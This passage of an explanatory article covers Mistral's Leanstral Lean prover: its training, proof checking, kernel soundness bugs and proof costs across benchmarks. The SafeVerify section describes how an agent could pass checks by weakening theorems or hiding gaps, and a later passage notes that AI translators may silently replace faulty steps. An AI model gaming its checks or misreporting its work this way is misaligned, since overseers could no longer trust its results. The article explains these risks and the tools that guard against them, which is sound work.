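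Home hardware is also slow. SEBK4C's version wrote 33 tokens a second on a PC with two RTX 4090 graphics cards. One of the proofs in Mistral's announcement, about the speed of a data structure called an AVL tree, used 2.7 million tokens, which would take about 23 hours to write at that rate. The real time could be shorter if the total includes text the model read, since reading is faster than writing. A mathematician who can leave a PC running overnight may find the wait acceptable to avoid the rental bill.

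### Hosting by other companies

Another company could spare users this work by running Leanstral and charging per token, and it wouldn't need Mistral's permission. It's unclear whether any company does this now. In July, Hugging Face listed no hosting provider for mvid's 4-bit version, but that doesn't rule out a host for the original weights.

The business case for hosting the model looks weak. Hugging Face counted 306 downloads of mvid's version in one month and 828 of SEBK4C's. That is respectable for a specialised tool, but a host would have to keep more than 100 GB of expensive GPU memory ready for perhaps a handful of paying customers at any one time. A general-purpose model of the same size would attract many more customers.

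A student who relied on the free endpoint can't count on finding another hosted API to replace it. Unless a university lends its machines, the student will probably have to rent a large GPU for an afternoon, load one of the 4-bit versions and have the theorems ready before the rental starts.

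## How Leanstral finds a proof and what Lean's check guarantees

On a hard theorem, Leanstral may write dozens of faulty proofs before it finds one that works. The failures use computing time but don't make the final proof less reliable, because Lean's kernel checks that proof independently of earlier attempts. A model that is often wrong can therefore still produce many sound proofs. Contracts drafted by a model have no such check, so a lawyer has to read every draft.

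Lean's designers guarded against unreliable software long before language models wrote proofs. Tactics such as `grind` are complicated programs with bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they build. According to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't threaten the system as a whole. The kernel checks Leanstral's proofs in the same way, though Leanstral is far less predictable than a tactic.

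Automatic checking matters more as proofs grow too long for any referee to read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Mistral AI's download page for the weights unintentionally shows what can happen without the check. A sample answer from Leanstral defines a counter that moves from n to n + 1. It also includes a lemma, `reach_positive`, that the counter can go from 0 to any positive number, with the comment that the proof is "now trivial (by induction)". The lemma is false because the definition covers only a single step, so it connects 0 to 1 but not to 2. Leanstral had no access to Lean in this example. Lean would have rejected any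 proof of the lemma that Leanstral tried to compile.

### The proof loop

A simple theorem is enough to show how the loop works. Adding two natural numbers gives the same result in either order, and in Lean, with the proof still missing, this reads:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, describes it as a universal proof, since it closes any goal, true or false. Lean warns about it but lets people carry on working, which is useful when they want to fill in a long proof piece by piece. Leanstral has to replace it with a real proof:

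1. The model tries `rfl`, a tactic that succeeds if the two sides are equal by definition.
2. Lean rejects this, because it can't work out either sum without knowing the numbers. The error message includes the goal that remains, `a + b = b + a`.
3. The model reads the message and tries `grind` instead.
4. The kernel accepts the new proof, and the loop ends.

Lean can now make some of these suggestions without a language model. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), a release note in the Lean Language Reference, shows Lean proposing `grind`, among other tactics, when a user leaves the proof of this same theorem blank. Leanstral is more useful when no single tactic is enough and someone has to work out the intermediate steps.

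The statement may also be false. If it had been a − b = b − a, Leanstral could have disproved it with a = 2 and b = 1, because 2 − 1 is 1, but 1 − 2 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives. If the model finds neither a proof nor a disproof, it stops when its token budget runs out. That isn't evidence either way, because the theorem may be false or may just need a longer search.

### How Mistral trained the model

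According to Mistral AI, Leanstral learned to work this way in three stages: mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mid-training usually means continuing to train an existing language model on a large amount of text from a chosen field. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

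Mistral has not disclosed how much data it used at each stage. The best public guide is a similar project by MiniMax, the Chinese AI company that invented the reinforcement-learning method Mistral used. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company reports that it continued training an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens, with 70% of the data from science, code, books and reasoning. It then fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions, about 60% of them in mathematics and coding. The reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 GPUs, at a rental cost of $534,700. M1 has almost four times as many parameters as Leanstral, so Mistral's figures could be very different.

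MiniMax's method is called CISPO, short for "clipped IS-weight policy optimization", where IS stands for importance sampling. The model first makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i receives a reward R(i). CISPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

```
A(i) = (R(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Suppose the model tries a theorem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for a failure. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage, A, of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from the group. The most useful theorems are therefore those the model proves only some of the time.

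Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase this quantity:

```
J = average over problems of  (1/N) × Σ  w′ × A × log p

w  = p / p_old
w′ = w, or 1 + ε if w is larger than that
```

The sum Σ runs over every token in every attempt at a problem, and N is the number of those tokens. For each token, p is the probability the current model assigns to it, given the problem and the text so far. If A is positive, J increases when p does, so the model becomes more likely to write that token again, and if A is negative, it becomes less likely to.

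The weight w is needed because the model changes during training. MiniMax updated its model 16 times with each batch of attempts, so by the later updates the model differed slightly from the one that had written the attempts. The ratio of the new probability to the old one corrects for this, but it can become very large for some tokens, which would make training unstable, so CISPO caps it at 1 + ε. Training treats the capped weight w′ as a fixed number and changes only log p.

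Earlier methods also had a cap but applied it differently. MiniMax first tried one called GRPO and found that it left some of the most important words out of its updates. The model rarely wrote "Wait", "However" or "Recheck", though these words often mark where reasoning changes direction. If the probability of "Wait" in a successful attempt rises from 1% to 3%, w is 3. With ε at 0.2, GRPO would drop the word from the update, whereas CISPO would keep it with a weight of 1.2.

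That sounds well suited to a model that has to change course after an error message. MiniMax tested CISPO on a 32-billion-parameter model using AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. CISPO matched another rival method, DAPO, in half as many training steps. However, AIME problems have numerical answers, and the speed-up may differ for Lean proofs.

Later work supports the choice of method. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, who found that CISPO had the best long-run performance of the recent methods. MiniMax used it again for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The cap makes the updates steadier but slightly distorts them, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a trade-off between bias and variance.

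### Practising on theorems and in repositories

During reinforcement learning, Leanstral practised in two main environments. The simpler one was the loop described above, with one theorem at a time.

In the other, it worked more like a programmer. It could edit files, run commands and use the Lean language server, which provides a code editor with the remaining goals, the location of errors and the type of each expression. Mistral AI gave it tasks such as completing a half-finished proof in a repository or proving the smaller lemmas that a theorem needs. This is the kind of work people want from Leanstral when they open it in a Lean project. A proof that is correct in isolation may still fail in a repository if it lacks an import or uses a lemma's old name.

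Tasks like these can outgrow the model's 256,000-token context. When the context is nearly full, the agent replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary and continues, a process called context compaction. In Mistral's 2.7-million-token proof about AVL trees, this happened 22 times, or about once every 120,000 tokens.

If a summary omits an approach that has already failed, the model may waste tokens retrying it. Finished lemmas are safer because they are saved in files, where the model can reread them and Lean can recheck them. The worst case is probably a summary that slightly misstates the task, because the model might then prove the wrong theorem. Lean would still accept the proof, so the agent's work needs another check at the end.

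### What SafeVerify checks

Compiling a file shows only that it is valid Lean. An agent that can edit files might pass this test by weakening the theorem, assuming the hard part, or leaving a `sorry` in a lemma that the proof uses. This is a particular danger in reinforcement learning, because the model could learn to exploit any gap in the check that determines its reward.

Mistral therefore used its own version of SafeVerify to judge work in the second environment. The program compares two compiled files. The target file contains the theorems to prove, usually with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the other file is the model's submission. According to the *SafeVerify* documentation, it confirms that:

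- each theorem in the target appears in the submission under the same name and with the same statement;
- the submission has not changed any definition that was already complete;
- the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms;
- the kernel accepts everything in the submitted file when SafeVerify runs it through again.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The three standard ones, which include the axiom of choice, are part of Lean's usual logic. Lean records a `sorry` as an additional axiom, so the third check catches hidden gaps as well as openly added assumptions. The last check catches theorems that code has added without sending them to the kernel.

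SafeVerify doesn't recheck the libraries a file imports, so someone using an unfamiliar library needs another tool. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking, each including the protections of the ones before it.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor, or a build without errors or warnings | Catches an unfinished proof of the theorem itself |
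| A list of the axioms used | Catches gaps in other lemmas, and extra assumptions |
| lean4checker | Catches theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| comparator, with several kernels | Catches altered statements, deliberate tampering and bugs in a single kernel |

The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like proofs by someone trying to deceive the reader, and recommends comparator for both. Comparator works similarly to SafeVerify, but it compiles the submission in a sandbox so that malicious code can't interfere with the rest of the computer. It also compares every definition that the theorem's statement depends on, including those in imported files.

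Mistral's setup instructions for Leanstral include neither program. That hardly matters to someone proving one lemma who can see that its statement hasn't changed, but anyone who leaves the agent unattended in a large repository overnight has good reason to run one of the programs in the morning.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

In November Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, proposed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean. In slightly simplified form, they are:

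1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the Lean code. Computers can do most of the work on the other three. The second may require an expensive machine, as it did for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. SafeVerify and comparator address the third, and running several kernels addresses the fourth.

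The website Artificial Wasteland, whose content an AI model writes, asked these questions about its own 26 Lean files. Its article *The Footprint Moved* reports that two files no longer compiled in the latest version of Lean. After those two were repaired, all 26 passed six kernels. But 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved, and running more kernels would not have found them. The audit was small and AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed some errors.

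### A wrong proof that Lean accepted

Buzzard's fourth question was topical because Lean had accepted a false proof in July. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI help. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for decades, so a valid disproof would have been a major result.

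The proof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to Lean's kernel, which did not check one part of the definition of certain complicated data types. Lean checks that part before ordinary code reaches the kernel, so ordinary code could not trigger the bug, but a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could.

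Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that is never true. A system that can prove False can prove any statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its opposite. Gopinathan reported the bug on July 28. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later and released it as Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

Nanoda didn't have this bug, but the version that Kumar used had a different one, and his proof exploited both. The nanoda developers had fixed that bug about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

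Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that a second kernel helps much. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and compares using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs, which is much harder to arrange than one. Both points are fair, but an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof, so the episode is a better argument for updating the second kernel than for doing without it.

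A week before, Patrick Hulin had found another bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), also in the Lean Language Reference. By August 10 the developers had fixed five soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five could have caused even comparator to accept an invalid proof if the user had relied on the official kernel alone.

AI has also helped with the repair. One of the kernels that now come with Lean, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. De Moura explains that Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner also used AI to produce a version in another language, Rust, because the two compilers are unlikely to share a bug.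 When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

The proof about con-leche still assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so confidence in the new kernel depends partly on the official one.

Leanstral users have little reason to worry about a repeat of the Collatz episode. By December, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Old proofs are also easy to recheck whenever someone finds a new bug. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, while Leanstral may need far longer to find a single hard proof.

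### A right proof of the wrong statement

A mismatch between the theorem in Lean and the theorem in words is much more common than a kernel bug. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, for example, OpenAI presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary.

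OpenAI did nothing dishonest, since it never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. But a reader who sees a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that the code covers them all. The kernel's check won't reveal the mistake, because the proof of the corollary is valid.

Even if the statement is correct, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up does not follow the written version. An AI model translating a paper into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step without reporting the change.

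Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is true, however the model proved it. But someone who wants to reuse the method in the paper may find that the Lean proof doesn't support the step they need. A student who asks Leanstral to check a homework proof could also be misled, because the model may find a different proof and leave the student's mistake undiscovered.

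Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. By their measure, the task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can always answer. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all of mathematics, but it doesn't stop a mathematician from reading one theorem carefully and deciding whether the Lean version is right.

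### A definition that doesn't match its name

A statement can look right and still be wrong because of a definition elsewhere. For example, the name of Leanstral's `reach_positive` suggests that the counter may take any number of steps, but the definition allows only one. Lean doesn't check whether a name's English meaning matches its definition, so a programmer could define "prime" to mean "even" and still prove theorems about it.

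This is harder to notice in a large project. In November the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These definitions cover, among other things, the sporadic groups, which fit none of the general families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

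He nevertheless considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. A mistake in the definition of one group would probably have made the classification false, and then Axiom's system could not have proved it. This reasoning works well for a theorem with so many interlocking parts, but it is much weaker when a mistaken definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

Problems that ask the model to supply a definition are particularly easy to pass without solving. *Comparator*, the documentation for that tool, gives the example of deciding whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver must define an answer and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one line. The kernel would accept this, because every statement is equivalent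 to itself. Comparator's developers therefore require a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

### What cheaper proofs leave to people

Abundant formal proofs mainly help eliminate the mistakes that mathematicians make in long arguments, such as a forgotten case or an unjustified step. Wrong proofs that the kernel accepts are a separate problem. They were rare even before 2026 and should become rarer now that AI can search for kernel bugs and help prove that kernels are sound.

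An inexpensive prover can help expose some misstated theorems, but not all. If the mistake makes the theorem false, as in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, Leanstral could return a disproof, and the author would see the problem at once. Authors can also test a definition by asking for proofs of simple facts that should follow from it. A request to prove that the counter can get from 0 to 2 would have exposed the flaw in `reach_positive`. Few people would have written ten such tests for every definition when each proof took an hour of their own time.

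This approach fails when the Lean statement is true but isn't the one the author intended. If the corollary is stated in place of Lech's conjecture, Leanstral will never find a disproof, and the simple tests may all succeed. Someone has to compare the statement and its definitions with the original. That is far less work than reading the whole proof, but it grows with the number of theorems.

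## What a proof costs

Mistral's claim that Leanstral 1.5 makes proofs cheap rests mostly on its cost of about $4 per problem on PutnamBench. The benchmark has 672 problems from past years of the Putnam, an annual competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, each written as a theorem in Lean without its proof. Leanstral solved 587 of them, or 87%.

Mistral doesn't say whether it divided the cost by all 672 problems or only by those Leanstral solved. If it used all 672, the whole test cost about $2,700, or $4.58 per solved problem. If it used only the solved problems, the test cost about $2,350. The difference is small because Leanstral solved most of the problems. How long the model is allowed to keep trying affects the cost much more.

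### What more tokens buy

Leanstral made eight attempts at each problem, and Mistral AI counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Mistral also varied the token budget, the limit on how much text the model could read and write in one attempt.

| Token budget per attempt | Problems solved | Gain over the previous row | Tokens in eight full attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | – | 400,000 |
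| 200,000 | 244 | 200 | 1.6 million |
| 1 million | 493 | 249 | 8 million |
| 4 million | 587 | 94 | 32 million |

With a budget of 200,000 tokens, roughly one full context, eight attempts were enough for only 36% of the problems. More than half of the 587 solutions therefore needed a larger budget, and probably context compaction. Someone who stops Leanstral after a few minutes on a hard theorem shouldn't expect the headline result.

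The last increase, to four times as many tokens, let Leanstral solve 94 of the 179 problems still unsolved, just over half. The curve flattens partly because few problems were left to solve. Mistral published no results above 4 million tokens, so it's unclear how many of the remaining 85 Leanstral would have solved with a larger budget.

### Checking the $4

Eight full attempts use 32 million tokens, but most problems need far fewer. Mistral's announcement omits the average number of tokens per problem and the price per token, both of which are needed to check the $4 figure.

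The details may be in the technical report that Mistral promised in March, which seems to exist after all. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on Leanstral by nine authors, including Albert Jiang, Mistral's head of formal reasoning, and gives an address for it in the GitHub repository for Mistral's version of SafeVerify.

Leanstral was free, so Moalla and colleagues, who work at Meta and several universities, priced its tokens at the rates for Mistral Small 4, the general-purpose model in the same family. Those rates are 60 cents per million tokens the model writes and 15 cents per million it reads for the first time. Rereading costs 1.5 cents per million because the server caches the results of its earlier processing.

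Those prices allow a rough check. Suppose the eight attempts at a problem run side by side and all stop as soon as one succeeds. Then the 85 problems that Leanstral never solved used 32 million tokens each, or 2.7 billion altogether. The 94 problems it solved only with the largest budget used between 8 and 32 million each, and the easier ones used less. The total is between 4 and 8 billion tokens, or 6 to 12 million per problem. If the model generated all of those tokens itself, the cost was between $3.50 and $7.20 per problem.

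So $4 is plausible, though it's near the bottom of the range. The true cost could be lower than this method suggests, because some of the tokens are files and error messages that the model only reads. It could also be higher, because an agent resends its context at every step. Each reread token is cheap, but there can be a great many of them, and Mistral's counts seem to leave them out. The 2.7 million tokens of the AVL-tree proof, for example, were spread over 22 compactions, but if rereading counted, a few dozen steps in a single context could have used that many.

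### The rivals Mistral chose

Mistral compared Leanstral's $4 cost with an estimated $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 580 problems, and $54 to $68 for Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover. Leanstral was probably much cheaper than both, but the comparisons exaggerate the difference.

The $300 is an estimate based on computing time. At its high setting, Seed-Prover may spend up to 10 days on each problem using one Nvidia H20 chip. That is 240 hours, so the estimate assumes about $1.25 an hour. But 10 days is the limit, and an easy problem may take much less. Leanstral's limit is 32 million tokens, which would cost about $19 at 60 cents per million. If both systems reached their limits, Seed-Prover would cost about 16 times as much as Leanstral, rather than the 75 times that Mistral's figures imply.

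The prices for Aleph are Logical Intelligence's own figures, from two runs that solved 637 and 668 problems. They therefore include at least 50 problems that Leanstral couldn't solve. According to Moalla and colleagues, these are costs per successful problem, which may not be how Mistral calculated its $4. A better comparison is an earlier Aleph run, which solved 500 of the 660 problems then in the benchmark. It cost $23 per solved problem, still about five times as much as Leanstral for a lower score.

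Mistral acknowledged that some of the provers ranked above Leanstral cost far more to run, and that others had a proof in ordinary mathematical prose to work from. Goedel-Architect, one of the systems that had prose proofs, was also cheaper than Leanstral. It plans a proof as a network of lemmas and assigns a separate agent to each. With prose proofs and four attempts per problem, it solved 597 problems for $986 in total, or $1.47 per problem. Without prose proofs, and with one attempt per problem, it solved 508 at 44 cents per problem.

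Mistral AI compared Leanstral's score with the unguided version's but gave no price for that version. It is reasonable to leave the guided version out of a comparison of scores, because finding the idea of a proof is often the hard part. But a mathematician who wants to formalise a published theorem already has a proof in prose and would probably want the guided system. For that person, the relevant alternative to Leanstral is the guided system at $1.47, not the one at $54.

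### Failures and hard problems

Published prices are also hard to compare because developers treat failures differently. Suppose a prover tries ten problems. It solves eight at $1 each and fails on the other two at $20 each, for a total of $48. That is $4.80 per attempted problem, or $6 per solved problem. Developers who leave out the failures can report $1 per solved problem. All of these figures are accurate, but users who can't tell in advance which problems are too hard will pay $6 on average for each proof they get.

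The cost of an attempt is even less informative, because developers define "attempt" very differently. On PutnamBench, one attempt by Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its plan. AxProverBase, a simpler system that Mistral also compared with Leanstral, allows 50 rounds of work per attempt.

Moalla and colleagues tested their program on five research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved them in 82.5% of attempts. The average cost was $121 counting only the successes and $138 including the failures. The gap would be much wider for a prover that failed more often.

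An average also doesn't show how quickly the price rises with difficulty. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the same program solved 588 PutnamBench problems, one more than Leanstral, at an average of $5.28 per problem. Raising the spending limit brought the score to 670 and the average to $9.17, so the extra 82 solutions cost about $32 each.

The last two problems needed eight more attempts each, which cost an estimated $5,839 in total, nearly as much as the entire run up to then. One problem had an error in its Lean statement. After PutnamBench's maintainers corrected it, seven of the eight attempts at that problem succeeded, compared with one of the eight at the other.

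Leanstral's token curve implies a similar rise. Under the assumptions used to check the $4 figure, each of the first 493 solutions cost between $2 and $5, including spending on failures. Each of the 94 found with the largest budget cost between $13 and $27. A user with one hard theorem should therefore budget for much more than $4, and might still not get a proof.

Much of the money goes on problems that the prover never solves. By the same calculation, the 85 failures used between a third and two-thirds of all Leanstral's tokens. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, tried to reduce this waste by predicting when another attempt is worth its cost. Their program makes one if

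```
q − λc > 0
```

Here q is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, c is its expected cost, and λ measures how much the user minds spending money. If a proof is worth $20 to the user, λ is 1/20 per dollar, so an attempt that costs 50 cents is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 2.5%.

The program estimates q from the failures so far, including how similar the attempted proofs are and how often the same error message comes back. The expected cost is the average cost of the earlier attempts. On 85 PutnamBench problems, this method cost 28.9% less than making a fixed number of attempts, and it solved no fewer problems.

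Mistral gave Leanstral eight attempts and the same token limit on every problem, so a rule like this might have saved money there too. The saving could differ, however, because Rögnvaldsson and colleagues used a small prover that starts each attempt afresh, while Leanstral reads the error messages and repairs its own work. A long run of errors might mean that Leanstral is stuck, or that it is halfway through a difficult repair.

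### Independent tests

Moalla and colleagues wanted to know whether elaborate proving systems such as Goedel-Architect are necessary. They wrote h1, a simple program that lets a general-purpose model edit a Lean file, see the errors after every edit and search Mathlib for lemmas. If the checker rejects the finished proof, the model summarizes its findings and continues from there. The program stops when it has a valid proof or has used up its budget.

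The study priced the tokens each model used at public rates, including those from failed attempts. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model with open weights, h1 solved 598 problems at about $1.08 each. That was 11 more than Leanstral solved, at roughly a quarter of Mistral's price. The study doesn't mention any special training for Lean in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The $1.08 is an estimate too. The researchers ran DeepSeek on their own machines without recording how much text came from the cache, so they reconstructed the share afterwards as 92%. They also used DeepSeek's prices from April. By late summer its official rates were 1.6 to 2.5 times as high, depending on the type of token. At those rates, the same work would cost between $1.70 and $2.70 per problem, which is still less than $4.

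The program that runs a model can matter as much as the model. Moalla and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash in both h1 and AxProverBase on a problem from the 1972 Putnam. AxProverBase, which rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, compiled 287 versions without finding a proof, at a cost of $20.01. Of those versions, 175 failed because they imported a library file that didn't exist. In h1, the model made 20 small edits and solved the problem for 15 cents. Part of any price difference between Leanstral and DeepSeek may therefore come from the programs that ran them.

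*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also used DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a budget of $3 per problem. Its program splits a theorem into smaller goals and has the model predict what each would cost to prove. It then works on the plan with the lowest predicted total, and can switch to another if the first turns out to be expensive. Each goal has its own short conversation, so the model doesn't have to reread the entire proof history at every step.

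LEVER was tested on 80 problems chosen from those on which an open-source agent by the company NearAI had spent the most, excluding the 50 most expensive. The set is therefore harder than PutnamBench as a whole. LEVER solved 77 of the 80 at an average cost of 95 cents, and NearAI's agent solved 64 at an average of $1.44. Both averages count each failure at the full $3.

A token total is a poor guide to cost. In this test, LEVER read 17.9 million tokens per problem and wrote 0.62 million. The written tokens were 3% of the total but more than 40% of the bill, because the model reread most of its input from the cache at a lower price. Jain and colleagues assumed that both agents read 90% of their input from the cache, which gave LEVER a 34% cost advantage. Using each agent's actual share of cached input, the advantage falls to 16%.

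Competition problems may be a poor guide to what most users will pay. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 52 lemmas from four small formalisation projects, on subjects such as Ramsey theory and the fundamental group of the circle. These lemmas are closer to the routine steps in a mathematician's Lean project, and three-quarters of the original proofs were at most 15 lines long. Each model had one attempt of up to 30 minutes per lemma.

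| Model | Lemmas solved, of 52 | Cost per solved lemma |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | $0.041 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 52 | $0.080 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 51 | $0.162 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | $0.218 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49 | $0.398 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | $0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | $0.526 |

The costs include failed attempts. Three of DeepSeek V4 Flash's five failures were network timeouts, so its score is probably a little low. The scores are too close and the test is too small to rank the models by ability, but the most expensive model cost 13 times as much per lemma as the cheapest.

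Asher and colleagues didn't test Leanstral. Mistral reported that Leanstral cost a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.6 on FLTEval. Opus 4.6 has the same token prices as Opus 4.8. If the same ratio held in Asher and colleagues' test, Leanstral would cost about 8 cents per lemma, the same as Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo. That is only a guess, because the two tests used different tasks and different versions of Opus.

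Even the most expensive model in this test proved a lemma for about an eighth of Mistral's price for a Putnam problem. For everyday work, the difficulty of the lemmas can affect the cost more than the choice of model. If these prices carried over, a project with 1,000 similar lemmas would cost about $41 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $526 with Opus 4.8. The actual cost would be higher because some lemmas would need several attempts or a person's help.

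### PutnamBench after the summer

PutnamBench is no longer a good test of which provers are strongest. By September 30, five systems, including NearAI's agent with DeepSeek V4, had reported solving all 672 problems. The benchmark is still useful for comparing prices, most of which Moalla and colleagues collected.

| System | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 | $0.44 |
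| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | About $4 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, lower spending limit | 588 | $5.28 |
| Goedel-Architect with DeepSeek V4 models and proofs in prose | 597 | $1.47 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 |
| Goedel-Architect with Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 | $9.17 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 and extra attempts | 672 | $17.86 |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 |
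| Aleph Prover | 672 | $74 |

These prices weren't all calculated the same way. Goedel-Architect's developers don't specify their token prices, and Aleph's final figure leaves out attempts made before PutnamBench's maintainers corrected some of the problems. Such choices could easily explain a difference between $1.08 and $1.47, but not one between $1 and $74.

Prices have fallen quickly. Hilbert, a system from 2025, solved 70% of the benchmark at an estimated $244 per problem. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash could solve about the same share for 40 cents each. The Hilbert figure is uncertain because it is another group's estimate, made without a record of the computing Hilbert used for that run. Even if it is ten times too high, the price fell by a factor of about 60.

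Old competition problems may be unusually cheap to prove because a model may have seen their solutions during training. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, offers a partial check because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the problems did. In h1, the model proved all six for about $8 each. Low prices therefore don't depend entirely on familiar problems, though six is a small sample.

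### Is a specialised model still the cheapest?

Moalla and colleagues also provide the best evidence in Leanstral's favour. They ran it in h1 on 100 PutnamBench problems, alongside Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leanstral was the cheapest of the three for solving any number of problems up to 72. Beyond that, Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheaper, and it eventually solved 99. A person with many fairly easy theorems would have done well to start with Leanstral and send only the failures to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

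That comparison did not include DeepSeek V4 Flash, and no one has published a full PutnamBench run with Leanstral in h1. Leanstral might cost less than $4 when a more efficient program runs it. On the published figures, though, DeepSeek V4 Flash solves slightly more problems for less money, even at its higher prices from late summer. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, it solved 43 with a limit of $14.35 per problem, compared with 34 for Leanstral.

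A specialised small model was a cheap way to produce proofs in July, but probably not the cheapest, and the case for it had weakened by autumn. Mistral's low price depended on a model that uses few parameters per token and is good at Lean. General-purpose models have since become good enough at Lean that specialised training no longer guarantees a lower bill.

Leanstral's token price is also hypothetical now that the hosted model has closed. At the assumed $12 an hour, $4 rents the four-GPU machine for 20 minutes. To process 6 million tokens in that time, the machine would have to handle 5,000 tokens a second. A research group might come close by running many proofs at once, but one person working on one theorem would leave most of the machine's capacity unused and pay much more than $4 for the same number of tokens.

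Several companies sell access to DeepSeek V4 Flash by the token, and NearAI's agent is free to download. A student who lost access to Leanstral in September could use the two together and pay perhaps a dollar or two for a typical competition problem, without renting a GPU.

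## What cheap proofs offer mathematicians

Research mathematicians often need to prove lemmas about objects they defined only recently, in projects that few other people have read. They seldom need a proof of an old Putnam problem. Mistral tested Leanstral 1.5 on research work like this as well as on exercises, and the model's scores fall as the tasks get closer to research.

| Benchmark | Contents | Leanstral 1.5 |
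|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Competition problems, from elementary to the International Mathematical Olympiad | 100% |
| FATE-H | 100 algebra exercises, up to PhD exams and research papers | 87% |
| FATE-X | 100 harder algebra problems | 34% |
| FLTEval | Contributions to the project formalising Fermat's Last Theorem | 28.9% with one attempt, 43.2% with eight |

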